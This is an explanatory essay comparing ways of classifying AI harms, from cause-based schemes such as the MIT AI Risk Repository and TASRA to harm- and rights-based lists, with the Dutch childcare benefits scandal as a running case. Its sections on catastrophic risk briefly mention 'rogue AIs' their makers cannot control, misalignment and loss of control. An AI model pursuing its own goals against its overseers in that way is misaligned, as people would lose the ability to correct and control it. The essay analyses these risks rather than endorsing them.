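# Classifying AI harms by the human needs they threaten

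## What a harm taxonomy does, and where causes end and harms begin

A taxonomy of AI harms classifies the damage that artificial intelligence systems do, or might do, to people and to other things that matter. It names and defines each kind of damage, and usually groups narrower kinds under a few broad categories. Most published lists are, strictly speaking, taxonomies of risks, which are possible harms considered together with their likelihood and size. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) puts the number of such taxonomies at 74 or more, and the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that pools them, holds over 1,700 separate risks.

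A cause-based taxonomy groups risks by how they arise, for example through technical failure, misuse or competition between developers. A harm-based taxonomy groups them by the kind of damage, such as physical, financial or psychological. A needs-based taxonomy is a harm-based taxonomy that takes its categories from a theory of what people need or must be able to do. Whether it is better to sort AI risks by need depends on what the taxonomy is for.

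Keepers of incident databases use taxonomies to label events so that people can sort them. An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and one collection, the AIAAIC repository, holds more than 2,200 entries drawn from press coverage, according to Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*. Developers use taxonomies as checklists. The European Union's AI Act obliges the makers of high-risk systems to run and document a risk management process, so they have to decide which risks to include. Auditors use taxonomies to decide what to test. The auditing firm Eticas works from 70 narrow categories, and a full assessment of one system typically covers ten to thirty of them. Regulators want to compare one company's audit with another's, which is hard while every auditor uses different terms.

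### From root cause to the person harmed

Several steps lie between the origin of a harm and whoever suffers it.

1. A root cause is a standing condition that makes trouble likely, such as a revenue target or a gap in the training data.
2. A failure mode is a particular way in which a system, its makers or its users go wrong and so bring about harm.
3. An event is what then happens at some time and place: a car hits a cyclist, an agency sends a demand for money.
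4. A harm is damage to a person, group or other thing that matters, as distinct from whatever brought it about.
5. The person harmed is whoever bears the damage. That person need not have used the system, or even have heard of it.

Golpayegani and colleagues, who build machine-readable vocabularies for AI risk, divide the chain further. They separate a "consequence", the direct outcome that affects somebody's objectives, from an "impact", the further effect on individuals, groups, society or the environment. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects good applicants has a consequence for the employer, who fills the post badly, and an impact on the applicants, who go without the wage. They make this distinction because the international standards on risk management define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are those of an organisation. A company could therefore follow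 the standards carefully and still record only its own losses. The AI Act instead defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights.

Safety engineers draw the same chain as a bow tie. The unwanted event is the knot, with causes fanning out to the left and consequences to the right. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) draw one for a chatbot that produces abusive text. Poor monitoring by the developer is on the left, with adversarial testing as a barrier between it and the event. Psychological harm is on the right, and the barrier before it is a limit on how much a person can use the chatbot. One event can have many causes and many harms, so a list sorted by cause will group items differently from a list sorted by harm.

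### How catalogues mix the links

Many catalogues mix causes and harms. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticize lists that put "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" next to each other. They class lack of team diversity as a root cause, dataset bias as a mechanism (their word for a concrete way in which a risk surfaces), and only discriminatory outcomes as a harm. An auditor has to know what to measure (outcomes), where to look (mechanisms) and what to recommend (changes to causes), and a flat list doesn't show which entry serves which purpose.

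*Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) found the same confusion of causes with harms elsewhere. A Microsoft taxonomy classes "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, though a missing fail-safe hurts people only when something fails. A 2023 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch lists security breaches alongside monetary loss, which is a harm that breaches can cause.

The distinction is hard to maintain. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call dataset bias a mechanism, yet they give unrepresentative training data, which is nearly the same thing, as an example of a cause. Their top-level categories include Privacy and Confidentiality, which a person can lose, but also Organisational Readiness, which covers a firm's skills and leadership and is at the opposite end of the causal chain from any injury. The term "discriminatory outcomes" also does not specify the harm, since a refused loan and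 a missed cancer diagnosis can both be discriminatory outcomes even though the people affected have lost quite different things.

### How wide "harm" should be

System safety, the engineering discipline that spread through the nuclear and aviation industries between the 1950s and the 1980s, has focused mostly on physical damage to people and property, and more recently to the environment. This made sense because physical damage is visible, measurable and politically uncontroversial, and the machines of the time could do little other harm.

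Fearnley and colleagues want to add psychological harm, which they define as emotional or mental suffering or distress. Their cases include a chatbot that answered a factual question by telling the user to die. The definition is broad enough to include plain frustration, but a frustrating product isn't necessarily unsafe. They count a system as unsafe only if the risk of harm is unacceptable, which is a separate judgement. They exclude systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic institutions or entrenched discrimination, because these unfold slowly, depend on politics and economics as much as on any machine, and can't be identified from a model's outputs. They also worry that a discipline responsible for preventing everything bad would no longer have a distinct subject.

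The British government's AI Safety Institute went further, counting systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace how the meaning of "safety" has expanded outward to include injustice and human extinction, and downward to include milder problems of mental wellbeing. They decline to say whether this is progress. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes intangible harms but requires a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system.

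Much of this disagreement is about who should handle which harms. Fearnley and colleagues accept that economic and political harms are harms, but they assign them to "ethical AI" and reserve "safe AI" for damage to body and mind. That may be a sensible way to divide work among engineers, but it is a poor reason to leave lost income or lost rights out of a taxonomy. Omitting them would prevent anyone from using the taxonomy to count those harms, while users who don't need a category can ignore it.

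### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands introduced a childcare benefit in 2005. The state pays families in advance, covering up to 96% of childcare costs for low incomes and a third for high ones, and works out the correct amount afterwards. From 2011 the government pursued benefit fraud more and more harshly, and in 2013 the tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" to score applications.

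Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. Its developers had compared correct past applications with incorrect ones, and the more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. The model used several dozen factors, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and gave applicants without Dutch nationality higher scores. The authorities automatically approved applications with low scores. They immediately stopped payments to the applicants with the highest scores and sent their applications to a civil servant for review, without giving the reasons for the score. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship does not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, but this is hard to believe because the answer affected the score.

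The rules made being flagged disastrous for families. Officials could reclaim everything a family had received, easily tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. If a parent labelled as a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, officials presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to pay in instalments. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of the fraud operation, which gave them a reason to press claims whether or not the accusation was right.

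Journalists brought the affair to wide attention in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and in January 2021 the cabinet resigned. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had applied for compensation. About 69,500 had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to the Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025), though not all of them turned out to be victims. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000. The repair was still unfinished in July 2026, when the ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) addressed parliament's questions about possible overcompensation.

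Some families also lost their children to the care system. The official inquiry into those removals, the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), gives two counts:

| Who counted | Children removed | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics Netherlands | 2,090 | Children with both a protection order and a stay in care, January 2015 to June 2022 |
| Ministry of Justice | 3,532 | Every child for whom a court authorised removal, including moves to the other parent or to the family's own network |

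The ministry's lists cover 1,841 parents but give no dates, so some removals may have happened before the family's trouble with the tax office. Neither count includes "voluntary" placements, which parents sometimes accepted because they expected a court order if they refused. The commission suspects that the true number is well above both counts.

The number of removals the affair caused is even less certain. The commission spoke formally with 64 parents and 35 children, and concluded that in nearly all of these families the affair had damaged home life so badly that a removal eventually followed. It recounts the case of Janet, a divorced mother in The Hague who had to repay €40,000 within two years. She became depressed, the authorities removed her 13-year-old son, and she had no contact with him for four months. Interviews can show how debt led to removal in a particular home, but not how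 many removals the affair caused. The first statistical test of the link found that affected families were often subject to child protection measures, but found no evidence that the affair had made such measures more frequent. It covered only parents whose files the recovery organisation had fully processed.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, classifies this case under "Discrimination and Toxicity", and an automated classifier added "Loss of human agency and autonomy" and "Lack of capability or robustness". The database's *Dutch families* page dates the incident to 1 September 2018, five years after the tax authorities adopted the model. It also describes the flaw as counting a second nationality against applicants, whereas Amnesty describes a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship.

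The families' losses form a different list. They lost income when the payments stopped, and then fell into debt. Some parents lost their jobs, and some lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage. Couples divorced, and parents and children developed lasting mental health problems. Many of the removed children never finished their education, and many lost a close relationship with their parents and siblings. They often no longer trust the government or the agencies that are supposed to help them. For years, parents also had no effective way to clear their names.

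Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. The political drive against fraud was a root cause. Scoring people by citizenship and sending civil servants a score without reasons were failure modes. The event was the stopped payment and the demand for money. Debt was a harm that then caused evictions and illness. It also affected children, whom the model never scored. Removing citizenship from the model would have changed which families officials picked, but it would not have helped a family once they were picked.

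### Five tests for a taxonomy

The uses that people make of taxonomies suggest five tests, which apply to cause-based and needs-based schemes alike.

1. Coverage: every harm that matters should have a place. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents in 13 categories of harm, three of which, psychological harm among them, its makers had to add to a borrowed list of ten. Because it rates one incident at a time, it still misses damage that builds up across many events, such as the displacement of workers.

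2. Distinct categories: no two should be names for the same thing. This does not mean that each incident must fit in one category, since the Dutch families suffered many harms at once. The fault lies in categories where the same damage could go under either heading. Eticas has a workable rule for auditors, which is to split a category when it needs two methods of testing and to merge two that auditors would always test together.

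3. Agreement between coders: two people who read the same report should choose the same label. Raw agreement flatters a lopsided scheme. If two coders each put 90% of incidents in one category and 10% in another, at random, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. It is 0 for coders who do no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

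4. Help in choosing a remedy: a label should point towards something to do. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* separates six routes to harm, including failures of human oversight, and warns that remedies aimed only at the model could neglect that one. In the Dutch case "discrimination" suggests removing the citizenship question. "Unpayable debt" suggests instalments for everyone and smaller penalties for small mistakes.

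5. Help in setting priorities: a user with limited money should be able to tell what to deal with first. That takes a scale of severity and a rule for combining results, and the rule can decide the answer. When Galdon Clavell and colleagues graded published test results for leaks of personal data from a version of GPT-4, the leak rate was 0% with no prompting by example, 51% after one example of a leak and 84% after three. The average is 45%. Eticas grades by the worst result, so the model got an E, the lowest grade.

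## Classifying AI risks by cause

To build a cause-based taxonomy, researchers choose a few questions about how a risk arises, such as who acts and whether they mean to, and group risks that share the same answers. They can find the questions by collecting risks that other people have described and looking for distinctions that fit. The MIT AI Risk Repository was built this way. Researchers can also start with logic, as the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell did, and repeatedly split all possible cases in two so that none falls outside the scheme.

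### The MIT repository's causal taxonomy

The MIT AI Risk Repository began in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 published frameworks (*Repository Update*, 2025). It now has 1,725 risks from 74. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues explain in *The AI Risk Repository* (2026) that some frameworks sort risks by their causes and others by their consequences, and that categories designed for one kind of framework don't suit risks from the other. They therefore made two taxonomies. For each, they tried to classify a sample of risks with an existing scheme and changed its categories until the risks fitted.

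For causes they started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and ended up with three questions:

| Question | Answer | Meaning | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | 38% |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes it | 42% |
| | Other | Both together cause it, or the source is unclear | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
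| | Unintentional | It is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Other | The framework doesn't specify | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before anyone puts the system into use | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | It occurs afterwards | 62% |
| | Other | It occurs in both phases, or at no stated time | 25% |

Every risk gets one answer to each question, so there are 27 possible combinations. The most common, at 18%, is a human acting intentionally after deployment, such as someone using a chatbot to write fake news for political gain. An AI system causing unintended harm after deployment is second, at 14%. "Intentional" is broader than "malicious" here. A company that sells a product it expects to put people out of work would meet the definition.

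The percentages describe what people write about, because the coders recorded whom each framework presented as the cause. The repository also keeps equivalent risks from different frameworks as separate entries, so if thirty frameworks mention leaks of personal data, that risk counts thirty times. This is one reason why Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the repository a map of the territory rather than a tool for crossing it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements for the risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for the 42% that come from AI systems. Grouping risks by cause might help a regulator choose an instrument, but it would be a bad way to divide a budget, because the repository doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is.

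The Dutch benefits scandal is hard to classify on this scheme. A model scored the families and officials decided what happened to people with high scores, so the entity is "other". Developers chose the citizenship question before deployment and the payments stopped after deployment, so the timing is arguably "other" too. This isn't unusual, as 8% of the risks are "other" on all three questions. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and systems interacting, and that the frameworks they collected seldom explain how.

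### The domain taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues intend their other taxonomy to cover outcomes. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains | What they name |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | Mostly harms, or treatment that leads to them |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information; AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | A harm, then a fault |
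| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | A faulty output, then a harm to society |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | An actor and the actor's methods |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | A way of using AI, then a harm |
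| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits; increased inequality and decline in employment quality; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | Harms, plus two root causes (competition and weak governance) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values; AI possessing dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency or interpretability; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | Mostly properties of systems, plus one possible victim (the AI itself) |

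(In the last row, "capability" means what a system can do.)

This is a mixed taxonomy, although its makers present it as the counterpart to the causal one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, an online guide to the repository, defines one domain by "intentional misuse of AI systems by bad actors" and another by systems that fail to operate safely, without specifying an injury in either case.

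The mixture comes from how the taxonomy was built. Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and others, which had six areas and was closer to a list of harms. Many of the risks they had collected didn't fit, most commonly failures of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and competition or poor governance among developers, so they added categories for those. A taxonomy that has to cover everything in 74 mixed lists will probably be mixed too.

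As a result, the same harm appears in several categories. Someone might die because a terrorist used AI to build a weapon, because a patient relied on a chatbot in an emergency, or because an AI system failed in a critical job. Those deaths fall under three different domains, and none of the 24 subdomains is simply "death or injury". Weapons appear twice, once under misuse by people and once under AI systems capable of helping them.

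When a risk fitted several subdomains, one reviewer chose the most relevant, discussing it with the team when needed. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. This matters more now that MIT uses the domains to connect its other datasets. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website where a user picks a subdomain and sees the relevant risks, incidents and governance documents together. The website is useful, but it assigns each incident only one domain, even though many incidents span several.

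The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist. The average framework in the repository covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a company that relied on one framework would typically miss two thirds of them. Only 7% of frameworks include risks from interactions between AI systems, and 3% include the welfare of AI systems.

### Sorting by accountability

Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) deals with harms to whole societies. It borrows from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers begin with a condition they want to avoid and work back through the circumstances that could produce it. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, so do the endpoints. Critch and Russell ask whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were acting as one, and whether they acted deliberately. They get six types:

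1. Diffusion of responsibility: nobody in particular is mainly responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.
2. "Bigger than expected": a technology affects far more people than its makers foresaw. In one of the paper's invented stories, a company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks.
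3. "Worse than expected": a technology that its makers meant to do good on a large scale does harm instead.
4. Wilful indifference: the makers don't care enough about the harm to change a profitable product.
5. Criminal weaponisation: criminals turn the technology to harmful ends.
6. State weaponisation: governments do so.

Critch and Russell think a taxonomy is useful only if it exposes new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Covering every case isn't enough, since sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would do that too. Their taxonomy suggests outside audits and systems that auditors can understand as responses to indifference, and, for diffuse responsibility, a body that can watch many companies at once, because a single company may not be able to see the problem.

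The types are much less informative about harm. Unemployment appears in two stories of different types. In one (type 1), employers use an algorithm to screen out applicants who resemble past offenders, and those people turn to theft because they can't find work. In the other (type 2), a popular chatbot advises so many stressed young people to get some distance from their troubles that groups of friends leave their jobs and colleges together. Type 3 covers very different harms. It includes an email assistant that makes its users anxious and distrustful, and a mediation tool that gradually damages trade between countries and makes wars more frequent.

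A case can also be hard to classify because its type depends on what the makers knew. In the story about indifference, some employees warn that the company's automated testing may be hurting users. An outside auditor then finds no conclusive evidence because the system is too opaque, so the case would look like an honest mistake to outsiders.

### Short lists for catastrophes

People who write about the largest AI risks often sort them into only three or four causes. One widely used scheme has four sources of catastrophe. Malicious use is deliberate, as when terrorists use AI to create a pathogen. AI races put outside pressure on companies or armies to deploy systems too early. Organisational risks are accidents that result from poor safety practices. Rogue AIs are systems that their makers can't control, so the cause lies within the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and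 Sienicki, 2026) still uses close equivalents of all four.

One cause can lead to another. A company in a race might spend less on information security, and a thief might then steal one of its models and use it in an attack. That disaster would have three of the four causes, and a person classifying it would have to decide which to emphasise.

A simpler division has three categories. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm. Misalignment means that a system pursues outcomes that conflict with human values, whatever its developers intended. Systemic risks arise when AI becomes part of society in ways that gradually weaken people's control over it, for example by concentrating power or making people too dependent. Competition, accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate are "amplifiers" in this scheme, because they make risks in all three categories more likely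 and more severe. In the four-source scheme, competition is instead a category of its own. Treating it as an amplifier seems more accurate, since a race to develop AI harms people only once someone releases a dangerous system.

The word "systemic" has another meaning in European regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, names four systemic risks. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives them as:

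- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

A terrorist's biological weapon is misuse under the three-way division but a systemic risk under the code. Someone comparing two companies' reports on "systemic risk" would need to know which meaning each company used. The code's list is also mostly about causes. For example, it covers developers losing control of a model, but the term "loss of control" doesn't specify how people would then be harmed.

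Chin prefers to describe each catastrophic risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. Intent and entity mean much the same as in the MIT scheme. Competency is whether the system succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want. Polarity distinguishes one agent from many, and linearity distinguishes simple chains of events from feedback loops and cascades. The other two dimensions describe effects. Reach is whether the harm spreads to outsiders, and order is whether the harm is direct or a knock-on effect. If automation causes mass unemployment, the political instability that follows is second-order.

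Including effects is a good idea, but Chin's treatment of weapons shows how easily an analysis of causes can overlook the victims. Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", which Chin defines as mainly affecting people directly involved in the activity. This looks like a mistake, because the victims of a biological attack are mostly bystanders.

### Starting from a component or from a loss

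Engineers had methods for tracing causes long before they applied them to AI. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list a system's components, ask how each could fail, and follow each failure forward to its effects. In the traditional version, they score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. A failure with scores of 9, 2 and 5 gets 90, while one with scores of 5, 5 and 4 gets 100 and ranks higher, although its effects are much less severe.

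FMEA works well when harm starts with something breaking, but harm from AI often doesn't start that way. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in a complex system interact to cause a disaster that nobody foresaw, even if each part appears to be working. Chin recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at MIT, for risks of this kind.

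STPA runs in the other direction:

1. Analysts ask stakeholders which losses they could not accept, such as deaths, damage to property or the failure of a mission.
2. They identify the states of the system that could lead to those losses.
3. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what.
4. They look for control actions that would be unsafe. A controller might fail to act when it should, act when it shouldn't, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long.
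5. They ask why a controller might do that.

In the Dutch case, an FMEA of the risk model might well have caught the citizenship question, or the practice of sending civil servants a score without reasons. It would probably have missed the rule that let officials reclaim a whole year's money because of a missing signature, since that rule worked as written. An STPA could begin with "a family can't pay its rent". The control action would be stopping the benefit, which is unsafe if officials do it before anyone has read the file. The analysis would identify this danger even if the model were perfectly accurate.

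It would do so only if somebody had put the family's rent on the list of losses. If the tax authorities had been the only stakeholders, the list might have contained only money lost to fraud, and analysts using the same method would have recommended stopping payments faster. A fault tree also depends on which harms people choose to consider, because the engineer has to choose the condition at its root. Even a careful search for causes may therefore need to start from a good list of harms, and a theory of human needs is one source for such a list.

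### What sorting by cause does well

A record of incidents can't contain a disaster that hasn't happened yet, but people can still reason about its causes. Critch and Russell do this in a story about companies that automate themselves to keep up with their competitors, until mines, factories and freight firms trade mostly with one another and no longer need human customers. The companies then use up farmland and drinking water, and by the time people agree that this should stop, they depend on the companies. A list of harms could include "famine" or "extinction", but it wouldn't lead anyone to examine trade between automated companies.

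This is partly a difference between two research communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Ethics researchers have long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do. The two groups rarely engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to rate the papers, and it placed 95.4% of them in the category with the least engagement.

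The weakness of anticipation is that a plausible story isn't evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki break one route to extinction into a sequence with six transitions. The sequence runs from a dangerous use of AI, through its spread and failed attempts to stop it, to the failure of any recovery. They insist that every transition needs its own argument. Even if each had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 26%, and few of the transitions have evidence anywhere near that strong. Setting out the steps does show where someone could intervene.

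Sorting by cause can also identify who should act. Chin lists measures for each dimension. A developer can guard against deliberate misuse by checking who its customers are and making its models harder to steal. When many systems interact, somebody has to map the connections between them. A label such as "financial loss" doesn't identify who should act, since a bank, a software company or a legislature might be the one able to prevent the loss.

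How useful a classification by cause is to a regulator depends on how it sorts risks. Critch and Russell sort mainly by what a technology's makers intended, so most of their types lead to an organisation that can be regulated. The exception is type 1, where there may be no such organisation. The MIT scheme most often lists AI as the cause. A model can't be fined, so the regulator still has to find out which developer or operator to contact.

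## Classifying AI risks by the kind of damage done

A harm-based taxonomy lists possible losses, which an STPA needs as its starting point. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) counts even the MIT repository's mixed domain taxonomy as harm-based. Harm-based lists in current use range from five entries to about seventy. They come from annotated incidents, research papers, company policy, ethics and human rights law, and a list's origin affects what it is likely to leave out.

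### Lists drawn from incidents

CSET developed its AI Harm Framework over a year, while its staff annotated about 100 entries in the AI Incident Database. The framework divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. The suggested categories cover harm to people's physical health and safety, money, and property, and to infrastructure and the environment. Intangible harm can't be observed directly, even when its effects can. For example, a stranger can see a child cry at a violent video, but the video might also harm a child who doesn't cry. The intangible categories are detrimental content, bias and differential treatment, and violations of privacy, human or civil rights, and democratic norms.

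CSET included the intangible categories because annotators came across them, and it says the list is incomplete. Users can add categories or put whatever doesn't fit under "Other". For its own coding of the database, CSET cut the intangible list to three: detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. It chose these because they were relatively common, policy researchers were interested in them, and coders could identify them with reasonable certainty. It left privacy and psychological harm for possible later editions. These selection criteria are sensible for a small research team, but none of them concerns how much a harm matters to the person who suffers it. "Detrimental content", such as a false news article, is also more a possible cause of harm to a reader than a harm itself.

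The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses 13 categories of harm. Ten come from CSET, and the three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to find out what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model reads the reports of each incident and rates it in every category on a five-level scale from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". "Negligible" covers both small harms and no reported harm of that type.

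The categories of psychological and epistemic harm fill real gaps. Child sexual exploitation is a different sort of category because it is defined by a crime and a group of victims, and much of the damage would also count as physical or psychological harm. People who work in child protection have good reason to want it counted separately, but the overlap makes it harder to say what kind of thing the 13 categories classify.

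*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed list of harms drawn from incidents. More than 25 volunteers worked from over 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC repository, earlier taxonomies, and charters such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They deliberately left out causes and grouped 69 specific harms into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental.

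Abercrombie and colleagues compared these nine types of harm with eight other taxonomies, and no type appears in all eight. Psychological harm appears in seven and physical harm in six. Loss of autonomy, damage to reputation and damage to the environment each appear in three. Taxonomies of AI harm evidently differ even in their most general categories.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits this taxonomy much better than it fitted "Discrimination and Toxicity". The taxonomy has entries for lost benefits, lost livelihood (which includes homelessness), discrimination, denial of due process, depression and lost trust in institutions, but no good entry for a parent whose child was taken into care. The nearest is "alienation/isolation", which the taxonomy defines as a feeling of lacking connection with others. The human rights type has eleven entries, including loss of privacy, but none is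 about family life. This is surprising because the European Convention on Human Rights, one of the charters the group used, protects private and family life in the same article.

### Lists drawn from research, company policy and ethics

Renee Shelby and colleagues surveyed 172 research papers to develop a taxonomy of "sociotechnical harms" with five categories. Representational harms are demeaning or stereotyped portrayals, and allocative harms are unfairly withheld goods such as jobs or loans. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups of people. The other two categories are harms between people, such as harassment, and harms to society. Because the taxonomy is based on existing research, it reflects how much researchers in this field have studied unfairness. The quality-of-service category also doesn't specify what people lose. It covers both a user who has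 to repeat every command to a voice assistant and a patient whose skin disease an app doesn't recognise.

The AI company Anthropic uses a shorter list when it writes the rules for using its Claude models. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* gives five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. It calls them a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models*, the company expects to add others as they become relevant. Five headings are easy to remember in a policy discussion, but they are too broad for counting harms, since losing twenty dollars and losing a house are both economic harms.

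HARM66+, from *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026), has the most ambitious philosophical backing of these lists. It sorts 66 types of harm into eleven categories. Six are about individual people, and five are about the systems around them, such as ecosystems, infrastructure and companies. Khan and Prithula assess each category against eleven ethical theories, including utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and the ethics of care.

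Khan and Prithula applied the ethical theories only after they had finished the list of categories. For each category, they recorded whether each theory would condemn the harm directly (3 points), indirectly (2) or only under certain conditions (1). Physical or medical harm to people has the highest average, 2.91, and digital and technological harm has the lowest, 1.64. They also report that all eleven averages are highly statistically significant. The published figures match a test of whether each average differs from zero, which would presumably mean that every theory was neutral. The tests therefore confirm only what most people would already have assumed, that ethical theories aren't indifferent to injury, poverty or oppression.

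Their checks for completeness are more useful. Khan and Prithula fit every harm from about 1,500 AIAAIC incidents into their list, along with 13 categories of social risk from a review of 1,781 documents. They also tested the list on the harms in 16 works of science fiction, which is a reasonable way to look for damage that hasn't happened yet. Unlike Abercrombie and colleagues, they include "loss of family and community bonds".

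They also tested whether each category was necessary by asking whether removing it would leave some morally important harm impossible to express. All eleven passed. The test can identify unnecessary categories, but categories that pass can still overlap. For example, privacy appears under digital and technological harm, as "surveillance and privacy", and three times under reputational or identity harm, as medical, social and financial privacy. "Digital and technological" also describes where a harm comes from rather than what someone loses.

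### Rights as a source of categories

Human rights law is the main alternative to a theory of needs, because it already lists things people must not lose. The EU's AI Act relies on it when it sets out to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr et al., 2021) sets out a full procedure for the Council of Europe, the body behind the European Convention on Human Rights. A project team first identifies the rights its system could affect. It then assesses the impact with the people concerned, checks that there are ways to prevent and remedy violations, and keeps monitoring the system after release. The framework lists the relevant treaty articles for each group of rights. For economic and social rights, these include the European Social Charter's articles on social security, health and safe working conditions.

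A legal basis gives a list authority. If a company asks why social security is on the list, one can point to a treaty that governments signed. Someone who proposes a list of needs has to rely on a philosophical argument, which the company can reject. A right also identifies someone with a duty, and often a court that can order a remedy. Describing the harm to a Dutch family as "denial of due process" rather than "loss of income" identifies a claim that the family has against the state.

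Rights can also cover cases in which nobody has lost anything measurable, so a coder looking for an injury or a financial loss would probably find nothing to record. Leslie and colleagues quote a Council of Europe report on facial recognition in public places. Even if the cameras delete every face immediately, people who know they are being watched may change their behavior, and under legal precedent this "chilling effect" can count as a violation of private life.

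But some harms violate no right. As Leslie and colleagues point out, most discrimination statutes cover only specified characteristics, such as race or sex. An algorithm could deepen inequality without using any of these, for example by charging people more because of the phone they use or the time they apply. A lonely man might stop seeing his friends because he prefers a chatbot, or lose his savings by following its advice. Both are serious harms, but it may be hard to identify a right that anyone violated. Human rights treaties also mainly bind states, so what a company owes its customers depends on national law. The AI Act partly avoids these problems by naming health and safety separately, so it covers injuries whether or not they violate a right.

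Knowing which right was violated also doesn't show how much a person lost. A benefit payment that arrives a month late might violate the same right as one that never arrives, even if only the second leads to eviction. Leslie and colleagues ask teams to assess severity, but the teams and the people they consult have to judge it themselves because the treaty article doesn't provide a scale.

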